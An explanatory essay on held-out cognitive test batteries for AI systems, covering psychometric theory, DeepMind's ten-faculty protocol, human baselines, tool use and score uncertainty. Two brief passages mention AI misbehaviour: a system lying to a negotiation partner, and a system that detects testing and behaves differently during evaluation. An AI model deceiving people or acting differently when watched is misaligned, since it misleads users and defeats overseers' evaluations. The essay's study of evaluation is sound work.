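# Held-out cognitive test batteries for AI systems: how they produce a capability profile, and how far the profile is valid

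## Background: tests, abilities and profiles

A cognitive test battery is a collection of short tasks chosen to cover several mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Psychologists have built batteries for people since the early twentieth century, and clinicians still use them to find out what a patient can and cannot do. Researchers now give similar batteries to AI systems. They report the outcome as a capability profile: the system's scores on each ability, set side by side and usually compared with the scores of people who took the same tasks. Ideally the test material is held out, meaning that the testers keep it away from the system's developers and out of its training data. A prominent recent plan comes from Google DeepMind, where Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed testing systems on ten broad abilities, or cognitive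 faculties, with unseen tasks and a human comparison sample. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the full breadth of human mental ability.)

### How developers train and score a language model

Most of the systems tested with these batteries are large language models. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a language model is a program that developers optimise to predict the next word in a sequence. They start with an enormous collection of text, much of it from websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The model predicts the word that follows a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more likely next time. A large model has billions of parameters, and after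 enough repetitions it can continue almost any kind of text, including a worked proof or the answer to an exam question.

Developers then train the model further on narrower tasks. They give it examples of good replies. They also have it attempt problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or programming, and reinforce whatever led to success. No one designs a separate part for planning or social understanding, so developers cannot infer a model's abilities from its design and have to test for them.

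The usual test of an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model gets 410 of 500 questions right, its score is 82 percent. Kearns objects that AI researchers often report such a score as though it were the ability itself. The score measures how the model did on those 500 questions. Someone who wants the model to file a tax return cares about sums that appear on no benchmark, and needs an argument that the score predicts how well the model will do them.

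A single score has another weakness, which two invented systems make plain.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 90 | 40 |
| Reasoning | 80 | 50 |
| Attention | 50 | 80 |
| Learning | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |

The two systems have the same average score, but an office that needs an assistant to learn its procedures in the first week would probably be better off with System B. The tie also depends on the mix of questions. If the testers included twice as many memory questions as questions of any other kind, System A would average 70 and System B 60, without any change in either system.

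Real systems show the same unevenness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, on ten domains worth ten points each. GPT-5 got 57 points in total, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A profile keeps that zero visible, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem of averages, because each faculty score combines several tasks that someone has to choose.

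### How test batteries for people work

The smallest unit of a battery is the item, a single question or trial. Items with the same instructions and format make up a task, which psychologists often call a subtest. In Digit Span, for example, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it. The strings get longer as the task goes on.

Digit Span is part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, probably the best-known battery for adults. Its fourth edition (WAIS-IV) dates from 2008. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which gave participants the WAIS-IV, lists ten subtests in four groups: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed.

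A raw score on a subtest, such as eleven correct digit strings, means little until it is compared with other people's scores. Test publishers therefore give the battery to a norm sample, a large group chosen to represent some population, and express each later score relative to that group. The full-scale IQ on the WAIS-IV has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among people of the same age, so someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84 percent of their age group. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old can have the same IQ but quite different raw scores. An AI system has no age group, so whoever tests one must decide which people to compare it with.

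### From correlated scores to abilities

The examiner sees only scores on subtests. Psychologists infer "verbal comprehension" from these scores, and much of the evidence for it comes from correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. The table gives the correlations among four subtests of an older Wechsler scale in a Scottish sample. In Vocabulary people define words, in Information they answer general-knowledge questions, in Block Design they copy patterns with coloured blocks, and in Object Assembly they put together jigsaw-like pieces.

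| | Vocabulary | Information | Block Design | Object Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | | | |
| Information | .72 | – | | |
| Block Design | .45 | .45 | – | |
| Object Assembly | .32 | .32 | .58 | – |

Every correlation in the table is positive. For example, people who know many words also tend to be good with blocks. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern for school subjects in 1904, and later researchers have found it in one battery after another. The subtests also correlate more strongly within two groups, the verbal subtests (.72) and the subtests with blocks and puzzle pieces (.58).

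Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that could have produced such a table. It gives each subtest a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the subtest and the factor. Kearns writes the general form as x = Lf + e, where x is a person's scores, L is the loadings, f is the person's standing on the factors, and e is error.

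If a single factor explained all the correlations, the correlation between any two subtests should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. In the full Scottish data, with eleven subtests, the loadings on one common factor were .83 for Vocabulary, .80 for Information, .70 for Block Design and .56 for Object Assembly. For Vocabulary and Information the product is .66, a little under the observed .72. For Block Design and Object Assembly it is .39, far under the observed .58. For Vocabulary and Object Assembly it is .46, well over the observed .32. One factor therefore captures the general tendency of subtests to correlate, but not the clusters of more closely related subtests. Psychologists add narrower factors, here a verbal one and a spatial one, to account for what is left.

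The dimension common to all the subtests is the general factor, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a cognitive test. Spearman interpreted it as a general mental ability. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations between subtests could arise without such an ability, if the mind consisted of many small independent processes and each test drew on a large share of them. The cause of *g* is still disputed, and the correlations alone do not settle it. These correlations are also calculated across a group, so testing a single person or machine produces scores but no factors.

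Later psychologists arranged the factors in a hierarchy. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), and he and John Horn added further broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll drew on more than 460 data sets to propose three layers: many narrow abilities, a smaller number of broad ones above them, and general ability at the top. Their combined work is called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Its narrow abilities include induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition and took their ten domains for AI from it. Burnell and colleagues also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, and arrived at a different set of ten.

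### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, as when someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and sees 78 kilograms each time. That reading is a valid measure of weight but close to useless as a measure of fitness, because a rower and a chain-smoker may weigh the same. Reliability therefore does not guarantee validity. Validity does require some reliability, since a reading that jumped by ten kilograms between weighings would be a poor guide even to weight.

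Reasoning and attention have no reference standard like the known mass used to check a scale. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Evidence that a test measures a construct has to come from a web of predictions, which they called a nomological network. In their example, if a test measures proneness to anxiety, scores should rise with sweating palms under threat of failure and with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and should have little to do with social class or career plans. Each successful prediction supports the interpretation, especially when the predictions concern very different behaviours. When a prediction fails, the researcher must work out whether the test, the theory or the experiment was at fault. Construct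 validity is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A battery that reports ten faculties therefore needs evidence for ten separate inferences.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity, but showed how to put rough bounds on it. In one example, creativity is defined to exclude knowledge. If scores on a supposed test of creativity correlate .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of their reliable variation (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If they also correlate .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part, which would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl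 also considered coaching. A test is still valid as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but its validity is poor if only the score improves. The same reasoning applies to a language model whose developers have trained it on puzzles like those in the test.

### Machines that take ability tests

The idea of giving such tests to machines is about as old as AI research. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, described ANALOGY, a program for test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Evans supplied each drawing as a hand-made list of lines and curves. The program split the drawings into parts, computed relations such as "inside" and "above", formed a rule that turned A into B, and loosened the rule until it also turned C into exactly one of the answers.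 Evans estimated that the program, which could do only this kind of problem, could solve 15 to 20 out of 30. The median score for pupils preparing for college ran from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth.

Interest then lapsed for about twenty years, according to *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017), a review of about thirty such programs. It returned within AI in 2003, with a dispute over the value of such tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) argued in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that AI should in significant part be "Psychometric AI", with tests of mental ability at the centre of the field. That same year, Sanghi and Dowe published a student project, a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was good at number series and at word beginnings and endings, and it received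 the marks expected from random guessing on types of question it could not handle. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argued in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that this showed IQ tests had become specialised for people. A person who continues number series well is usually good at many other tasks, but there is no reason to expect the same of a 960-line program. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later recommended using many different kinds of task, and software that generates new items instead of a fixed list, so that a program could not pass with a collection of narrow tricks.

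Large language models partly resolve the old complaint, because one model can attempt every task in a battery without a programmer writing a routine for each. The newer batteries draw on several branches of psychology. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) turned WAIS-IV subtests into prompts and had clinical psychologists score the answers against human norms. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapted three established tests, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to notice that the sorting rule has changed. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 laboratory tasks and compared the results on each task with the human data from the original study.

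### What a profile takes for granted

Anyone who reads a profile as a description of an AI system's abilities makes four assumptions. The first is that the items are new to the system. Exposure before the test to its items, their answers or close variants is called contamination, and it can turn a reasoning task into a recall task. The second is that each task measures the faculty it is named for, so that a low score on an attention task does not come from, for example, a confusing answer format. The third is that human faculties are sensible divisions for machines, even though the correlations behind theories such as CHC come from people. The fourth is that the profile predicts something outside the test, so that a buyer who sees a low memory score can expect the system to lose track of a long piece of work.

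## A protocol with ten faculties, unseen tasks and a human sample

The four assumptions are easier to examine in a concrete plan, such as the one Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. In 2023, Google DeepMind had proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates systems by how capable and general they are. The scale did not specify how to measure the distance between a system and human ability, and the newer protocol is an attempt to measure it.

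### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues treat eight of the ten faculties as basic. They call the other two, problem solving and social cognition, composite because each draws on several basic faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers | Two of its sub-abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound or text | Object recognition, speech comprehension |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Word choice, tool use |
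| Attention | Focusing limited resources on what matters | Ignoring distractions, shifting focus |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | World knowledge, memory for events |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging confidence, correcting errors |
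| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Planning, inhibitory control |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Algorithmic problems, everyday physics |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Theory of mind, negotiation |

Attention tasks usually contain something to ignore. In the flanker task, which Hou and colleagues adapted for language models, the test-taker reports which way the middle arrow in a row points while its neighbours may point the other way. Their go/no-go task tests inhibitory control, the executive function of holding back a habitual response. The model must answer PRESS to one colour word and WITHHOLD to another. Hou and colleagues class both tasks as "cognitive control", but in the DeepMind list the flanker task would probably fall under attention and the go/no-go task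 under executive functions. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that many psychologists count the control of attention as an executive function too.

A common test of metacognition asks for a confidence rating with each answer. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's answers into ten bands by stated confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and subtracts the result from 1. A model that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 60 percent right has a gap of .30 and a score of .70. But a model that reports 60 percent confidence every time and gets 60 percent right has a perfect score, even though its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

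*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) also tests whether a model can act on such estimates. Before each question, the model chooses between a direct answer (full credit if right, none if wrong), a hint (half credit) and declining (quarter credit). Declining has a higher expected score than a direct answer when the chance of being right is below 25 percent, so the model chooses well only if its estimate of that chance is roughly correct.

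Theory of mind, part of social cognition, is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Items often describe someone moving an object while another character is away, and the test-taker must say where the absent character thinks it is. Harder items nest one belief inside another, such as one in *AwarenessBench* about where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks a turnip is.

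Learning and memory are harder to separate. Burnell and colleagues would call it a learning failure if a system could recall old facts but not update them, and a memory failure if it took in a new fact and later lost it. They place working memory under executive functions, despite its name, because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a separate component. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides abilities more finely, into 14 domains and 91 subskills. Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties as a hypothesis and a starting point, which seems right for a list with so many borderline cases.

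The list omits some things that matter in practice. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it for every faculty. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. A system could be excellent at negotiation and still lie to the other party, and the profile would show only its negotiating skill.

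### What a system does, and how

Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They take the distinction from David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical machinery that carries it out. This lets one test serve for a language model, a robot and a person. For memory, they drop the division into short-term and long-term stores, which describes the human brain, and ask only how much a system retains, how accurately and for how long.

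A profile made of percentile ranks addresses only whether a system is human-level, not whether it is human-like. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A system is human-level on a task if it matches people's accuracy. To be human-like, it must also make similar errors and be unsure about similar questions. Two systems with the same profile could therefore fail in completely different ways.

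The choice also fits poorly with Burnell and colleagues' definition of reasoning, which excludes automatic pattern matching. Whether a system reasoned or matched a pattern depends on how it reached the answer. Testers who see only answers have to infer this from its performance on problems that no memorised pattern fits. Unseen tasks therefore matter more for reasoning than for an ability such as world knowledge, where remembering the answer is the ability being tested.

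### The three stages

The procedure itself is short. Testers give the system a broad suite of tasks covering every faculty. They give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Then they calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, and set the ten results side by side. Burnell and colleagues place five requirements on the tasks:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness.
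- The tasks should be held out, ideally in private test sets.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Google DeepMind develops models that such a battery would test, so the rule matters for its own results too.
- The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. The easy ones belong there because AI systems sometimes fail where almost everyone succeeds.
- Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, such as multiple choice and open response, text and images, single questions and longer exchanges. Otherwise a system that happens to cope well with one format would appear to have the faculty.

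The first and last requirements conflict slightly. A task that isolates attention has to be simple and artificial, like a row of arrows, while a long exchange with images also involves perception, memory and language. Burnell and colleagues would presumably answer that each task should isolate one faculty, and that the set of tasks for that faculty should be varied. That works only if the battery has enough tasks per faculty that the unwanted demands differ between them.

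### No complete profile of a real system yet

The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are all of hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues had no adequate battery for profiling real ones. One system falls below the human median on some faculties, one is above the median on all ten, and one outscores everyone in the human sample on all ten. Burnell and colleagues point to useful existing tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the protocol, they added executive functions to the list of gaps and opened a contest on Kaggle, a data-science platform, to fill them.

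No ten-faculty profile of a real system appears to have been published by early December 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (late November 2026) describes a test of 20 basic capabilities with 544 text and image prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test is meant to check whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, even when the questions vary slightly. The announcement compares models with one another, not with a human sample.

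Other groups have produced parts of a profile. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* has 452 items for the same five faculties as the Kaggle contest. Hou and colleagues cover five groups of tasks, including working memory and social reasoning. *AwarenessBench* probably comes closest to the format, since Li and colleagues gave people and models the same questions. They tested 18 models on 15 functions across metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and gave 153 of the questions to 36 people: twelve engineers, twelve doctoral students and twelve high-school students.

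On that subset the engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The models ranged from 42.3 to 66.8, with a median of 57.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model surpasses the human average overall. However, it leads the engineers by only a tenth of a point, and with twelve people in that group, a small change in one engineer's score could reverse the result. The more informative breakdown by function shows that the top model score beat all three groups on nine of the thirteen functions on which people could be tested, and the median model score beat them on one.

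### Who the people are

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They argue that real-world tasks call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education. They ask for a large sample but do not specify a size.

This rule excludes children and all adults who left school earlier, which in many countries is a large share of the population. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's adults qualify, and that a system outperforms half of them and 80 percent of the rest. The system would be at the 50th percentile under the DeepMind rule and the 62nd among all adults. The sample also includes experts only in proportion to their numbers. A thousand adults might include two or three doctors and quite possibly no research mathematician,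 so a system at the 99th percentile in problem solving has not necessarily matched a specialist in anything. Burnell and colleagues similarly caution that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

"Human level" therefore depends on which humans the testers choose for comparison. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers tend to compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers. They would compare models with the whole world population instead. If *p* is the share of people in the world who would answer an item correctly, the item's difficulty level is L = −log*B*(*p*), where the base *B* is the factor by which *p* falls from one level to the next. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level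 1, and an item that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p*. They start from published results of school assessments and ability tests, describe the people who took them, and ask a language model to predict how the world population would do on the same item. Where tests had enough demographic detail, they checked the method by predicting the full sample's results from those of subgroups, and the best versions had low errors. That is encouraging, but a full sample of test-takers is still much narrower than the world population. It's also a little uncomfortable that a language model helps construct the scale for measuring other language models.

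Human scores can also distort a profile when they come from different samples for different tasks. No group of people has taken all 13 of the tasks that Hou and colleagues used, so they draw their human data from several studies, some of which supply more than one task. If the people in one study were more able than those in another, a model would look worse on the first study's tasks simply because it was compared with stronger people. The DeepMind protocol avoids this problem as long as the same people take the whole battery, but that would take them a long time. Even the 153 questions in *AwarenessBench* could take a participant up to five hours.

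### Whether the people were trying

A large and representative human sample is of little use if the participants don't pay attention. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared models and people on whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Many of the online participants were inattentive, so the human score was calculated in two ways to correct for this. A majority vote among all 48 participants was right 86.2 percent of the time. The second method excluded people who did worse than chance on the items that depended on context, then kept the better half of the rest. The remaining 20 people had a mean score of 78.5 percent. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5 percent, which was higher than both human scores. A model that scored 82 percent would have been ahead of people by the second method but behind them by the first.

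Both corrections change what the baseline represents. A majority vote gives the score of a group, which can be right more often than most of its members. Selecting people by their scores removes careless participants, but also those who tried and found the task hard, which raises the human score. Checks that don't depend on ability are a better way to find careless participants. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, included dummy scenarios that told participants which option to choose. It recruited adults with work experience and had seven of them judge each of 1,200 scenarios, which gave 8,400 decisions.

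*Artificial Effort* (2026) points out that people adjust their effort to what they earn from it, whereas telling a language model that it will be paid has no significant effect on its accuracy. The study attributes this to models always working at the maximum their architecture allows. That is a bit too simple for models that can use more or less computation before answering. Li and colleagues, for example, set such models to medium effort where they could. The tester therefore sets effort through payment for people and through a configuration option for models, and a fair comparison would report both.

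Such details often go unreported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, their incentives to do well, and how the human test differed from the AI test. None of these details is specific to chemistry, and a cognitive profile would need them for each of its ten human baselines.

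Even attentive, well-paid people can score poorly if the answer key is wrong. Ying and colleagues paid 117 people 15 dollars an hour to answer questions from nine existing AI benchmarks, mostly on social and moral judgement. The participants' answers matched the official key 69.7 percent of the time on average, and only 45 percent of the time on a task about supportive language, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one item, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was marked as unsupportive in the key, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that reproduced the key would outscore most of these people, but it would be odd to credit it with better social cognition. Tests of the social faculty are more prone to this problem than logic puzzles, which rarely have disputed answers.

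### The same conditions, with or without tools

Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. *GAIN* came close. People read the same prompt as the models, and the only difference was that people pressed a button where the models wrote structured text. Memory tasks are harder to equalise. In the digit-span task that Hou and colleagues gave to models, the digits stay visible in the model's input. Models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists correctly in their original order, against 33 percent for people, who had to remember the digits. Hou and colleagues rightly decline to treat these figures as estimates of capacity.

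When an AI system can use tools, testers must decide whether to test the language model alone or the whole system. A language model on its own only turns input into output. The products that people use wrap it in a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that a score for the model alone would not describe what users get. They add that the human brain also consists of interacting modules, and nobody judges a person's intelligence by testing those modules one at a time.

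They also raise the main objection, which is that if the harness counts as part of the system, the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. In their example, a tester wants to measure memory for historical events, but the system can search the web, so a perfect score would show only that it searches well. At a minimum, they propose giving the people in the baseline the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures search instead of memory for both groups.

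Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a related problem they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. For example, web search can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts, and a very long input window can hide that the model retains nothing between sessions, because a user can paste in an entire body of code. They consider such workarounds brittle and expect them to fail on work that takes days or weeks.

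*Gubernaut* (2026) suggests a way to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. It evaluates a software controller that sits on top of a language-model agent, and uses the DeepMind faculties to identify what the controller could affect. Reasoning and problem solving, for example, come from the underlying model. In a paired test, the same agent runs with and without the controller, and the difference is the controller's contribution. A tester could do the same with web search in the history example. A buyer could use the score with search to judge what to expect from the product, while the score without it would give some evidence about memory. The tester can report both scores unless the developer refuses to let search be switched off.

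### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, published five months before the DeepMind protocol, also uses ten components but works differently. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their CHC-based components count equally, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

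| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some fluency tasks |
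| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The project's website still showed only these two models in August 2026, and no later scores seem to have appeared. The table therefore covers only 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems.

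Hendrycks and colleagues do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples, and leave graders to assess a system with the best tests available at the time. They argue that any fixed dataset covers an ability incompletely, so a system can solve the dataset without solving the task. They do not require held-out material, but they warn that companies sometimes train on questions close to those in a test, and advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. This flexibility should help the definition stay useful over time. However, as they accept, different graders can give the same system different scores, so a rise from 57 to 65 might come from a change in the model or a change of grader.

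The zero for long-term storage could depend on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system. The tasks include recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation or the plot of a film from the previous weekend. A product that saves notes after each conversation and looks them up later might pass some of these tasks. Under the DeepMind rule, those passes would count because the notes are part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would have some reason to call this use of notes another contortion, although they accept that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

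Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that lack a robust comparison with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the standard of a "well-educated adult" into the tasks, and the score does not show what share of real adults would reach it. They note that full marks would require mastery across all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead based its 2025 AI capability indicators on expert judgement. Experts can weigh very different kinds of evidence and rate abilities for which no good test exists. But their ratings are harder to check than a task score, which anyone with access to the items and the system can try to reproduce.

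### People as the yardstick

All of these schemes use human ability as the reference. Hendrycks and colleagues give the simplest reason, that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Romero and colleagues argue that comparisons with people help determine which human tasks AI can automate, and help the public and policymakers understand the risks, because everyone has some sense of what people can and cannot do. Psychology also has a century of tasks and theory to draw on, and no comparable body of work exists for machine abilities.

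Burnell and colleagues admit that the fit is imperfect, since some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. They also point out that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly and perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Text falls in between, because a person reads it with the eyes or fingers, while a language model receives it as numerical codes for words and parts of words. Burnell and colleagues count this as a kind of perception, and their minimum standard is that a system should understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

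In *AwarenessBench*, the median model beat all three groups of people on only one function, which was recognising whether a piece of text belongs to an AI system's training, evaluation or ordinary use. This ability matters in an AI system because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. People have never needed the ability, so their scores are meaningless as a baseline for it.

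The human reference is most informative when a system falls short of it. If a system cannot do something that most adults can, it lacks part of human generality, whatever else it can do. A system that outperforms everyone in the sample has reached the end of the scale, and the profile cannot distinguish it from a system ten times better. There is no human scale for abilities that people lack, and Burnell and colleagues leave those to later versions of the taxonomy.

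## How task scores become a profile, and how stable its shape is

Testers calculate a system's place on the human scale in several steps, each involving a choice that can change the result. Burnell and colleagues leave most of these choices open. They note many ways to calculate a faculty score, the simplest of which is to combine the results of the tasks within that faculty.

### From answers to a percentile

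The testers mark each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and average the marks to get a task score. Then they combine the scores of tasks that measure the same ability. Suppose two tasks measure attention. On the first, people average 95 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and on the second they average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 15. A system scores 92 and 75. Its plain average is 83.5, against 77.5 for people, which puts it at about the 78th percentile if people's scores on the two tasks are unrelated. But the system is one standard deviation below the human mean on the first task and one above it on the second. If the testers convert each score to standard deviations before averaging, these differences cancel out and the system is at the 50th percentile. The plain average gives the second task more influence only because people differ more on it. Either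 method is defensible, but the testers should pick one before they see the results.

The last step is to compare the system's score with human scores. If people answer an average of 70 out of 100 items correctly for a faculty, with a standard deviation of 10, a system that gets 80 right is one standard deviation above the human mean. If human scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 84 percent of people score lower, so the system is at the 84th percentile.

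That figure is much less certain than it looks, because the 100 items are only a sample of the questions the testers could have asked. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score will include the system's true score about 95 percent of the time. The table shows this range for a system that gets 80 percent right on tests of different lengths.

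| Number of items | Range of scores | Range of percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 to 96 | 27th to 99th |
| 100 | 72 to 88 | 58th to 96th |
| 400 | 76 to 84 | 73rd to 92nd |
| 1,600 | 78 to 82 | 79th to 88th |

With 100 items, the system could be anywhere from slightly better than a typical adult to better than 96% of adults. Testing more people would not narrow this range much. If a thousand people take the test, the share who score below 80 has a standard error of only about one percentage point. Small samples are a serious problem, though. With groups of twelve, as in *AwarenessBench*, the standard error would be about eleven points.

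Percentiles also enlarge some score differences and shrink others. In the example, a rise from 70 to 80 moves a system up 34 percentile points, while a rise from 90 to 100 moves it up two. A profile can also have a peak that comes entirely from differences in how widely human scores vary on each faculty. If a system scores ten points above the human mean on two faculties, and the human standard deviation is 5 points on one and 20 on the other, it will be at the 98th percentile on the first and the 69th on the second.

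### What an error bar leaves out

The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty. One is the quality of the tasks, including how well the testers wrote the prompts. Another is construct validity, since a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. The third is randomness in the system, which can answer the same question differently each time, especially when the task has many steps.

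Randomness is the easiest of these to measure, because a tester only has to run the test again. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times on the same questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The standard deviation of the total scores between runs was only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. Such a figure should not be used as the error bar for an ability, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A model that always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right has no variation between runs, but it might get 75 or 85 on a different hundred questions.

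To measure the effect of wording, testers have to vary the wording. ReliabilityBench, one of the data sets that Romero and colleagues used to calibrate their scale, has 27 versions of the prompt for each of its 401 questions.

Publishers of tests for people face a similar choice. Many calculate error ranges from internal consistency, which measures how well the parts of a test agree on a single occasion. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, a study of the IDS-2 intelligence battery, argues against relying on one such figure for everyone. It recommends retesting people or, probably better, giving them a second, parallel form of the test. Parallel forms are expensive to develop, and people learn from the first sitting. Both problems are smaller for AI systems, at least when software can generate new items and the model keeps nothing between sessions.

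### What an item response model adds

A plain average treats a hard item and an easy one alike. Item response theory instead models each test-taker's chance of success on each item. The two-parameter version is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

P is the chance that a test-taker answers the item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The test-taker's ability is θ (theta). The item's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale as ability, so a test-taker whose θ equals *b* has a 50 percent chance. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance rises as ability increases.

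For example, suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and two test-takers have abilities of 1 and −1. If *a* is 1, their chances of answering correctly are 73 and 27 percent. If *a* is 2, their chances are 88 and 12 percent, so the item separates them better. Testers don't know *a*, *b* or θ in advance. They collect answers from many test-takers on many items and use software to find the values that fit those answers best.

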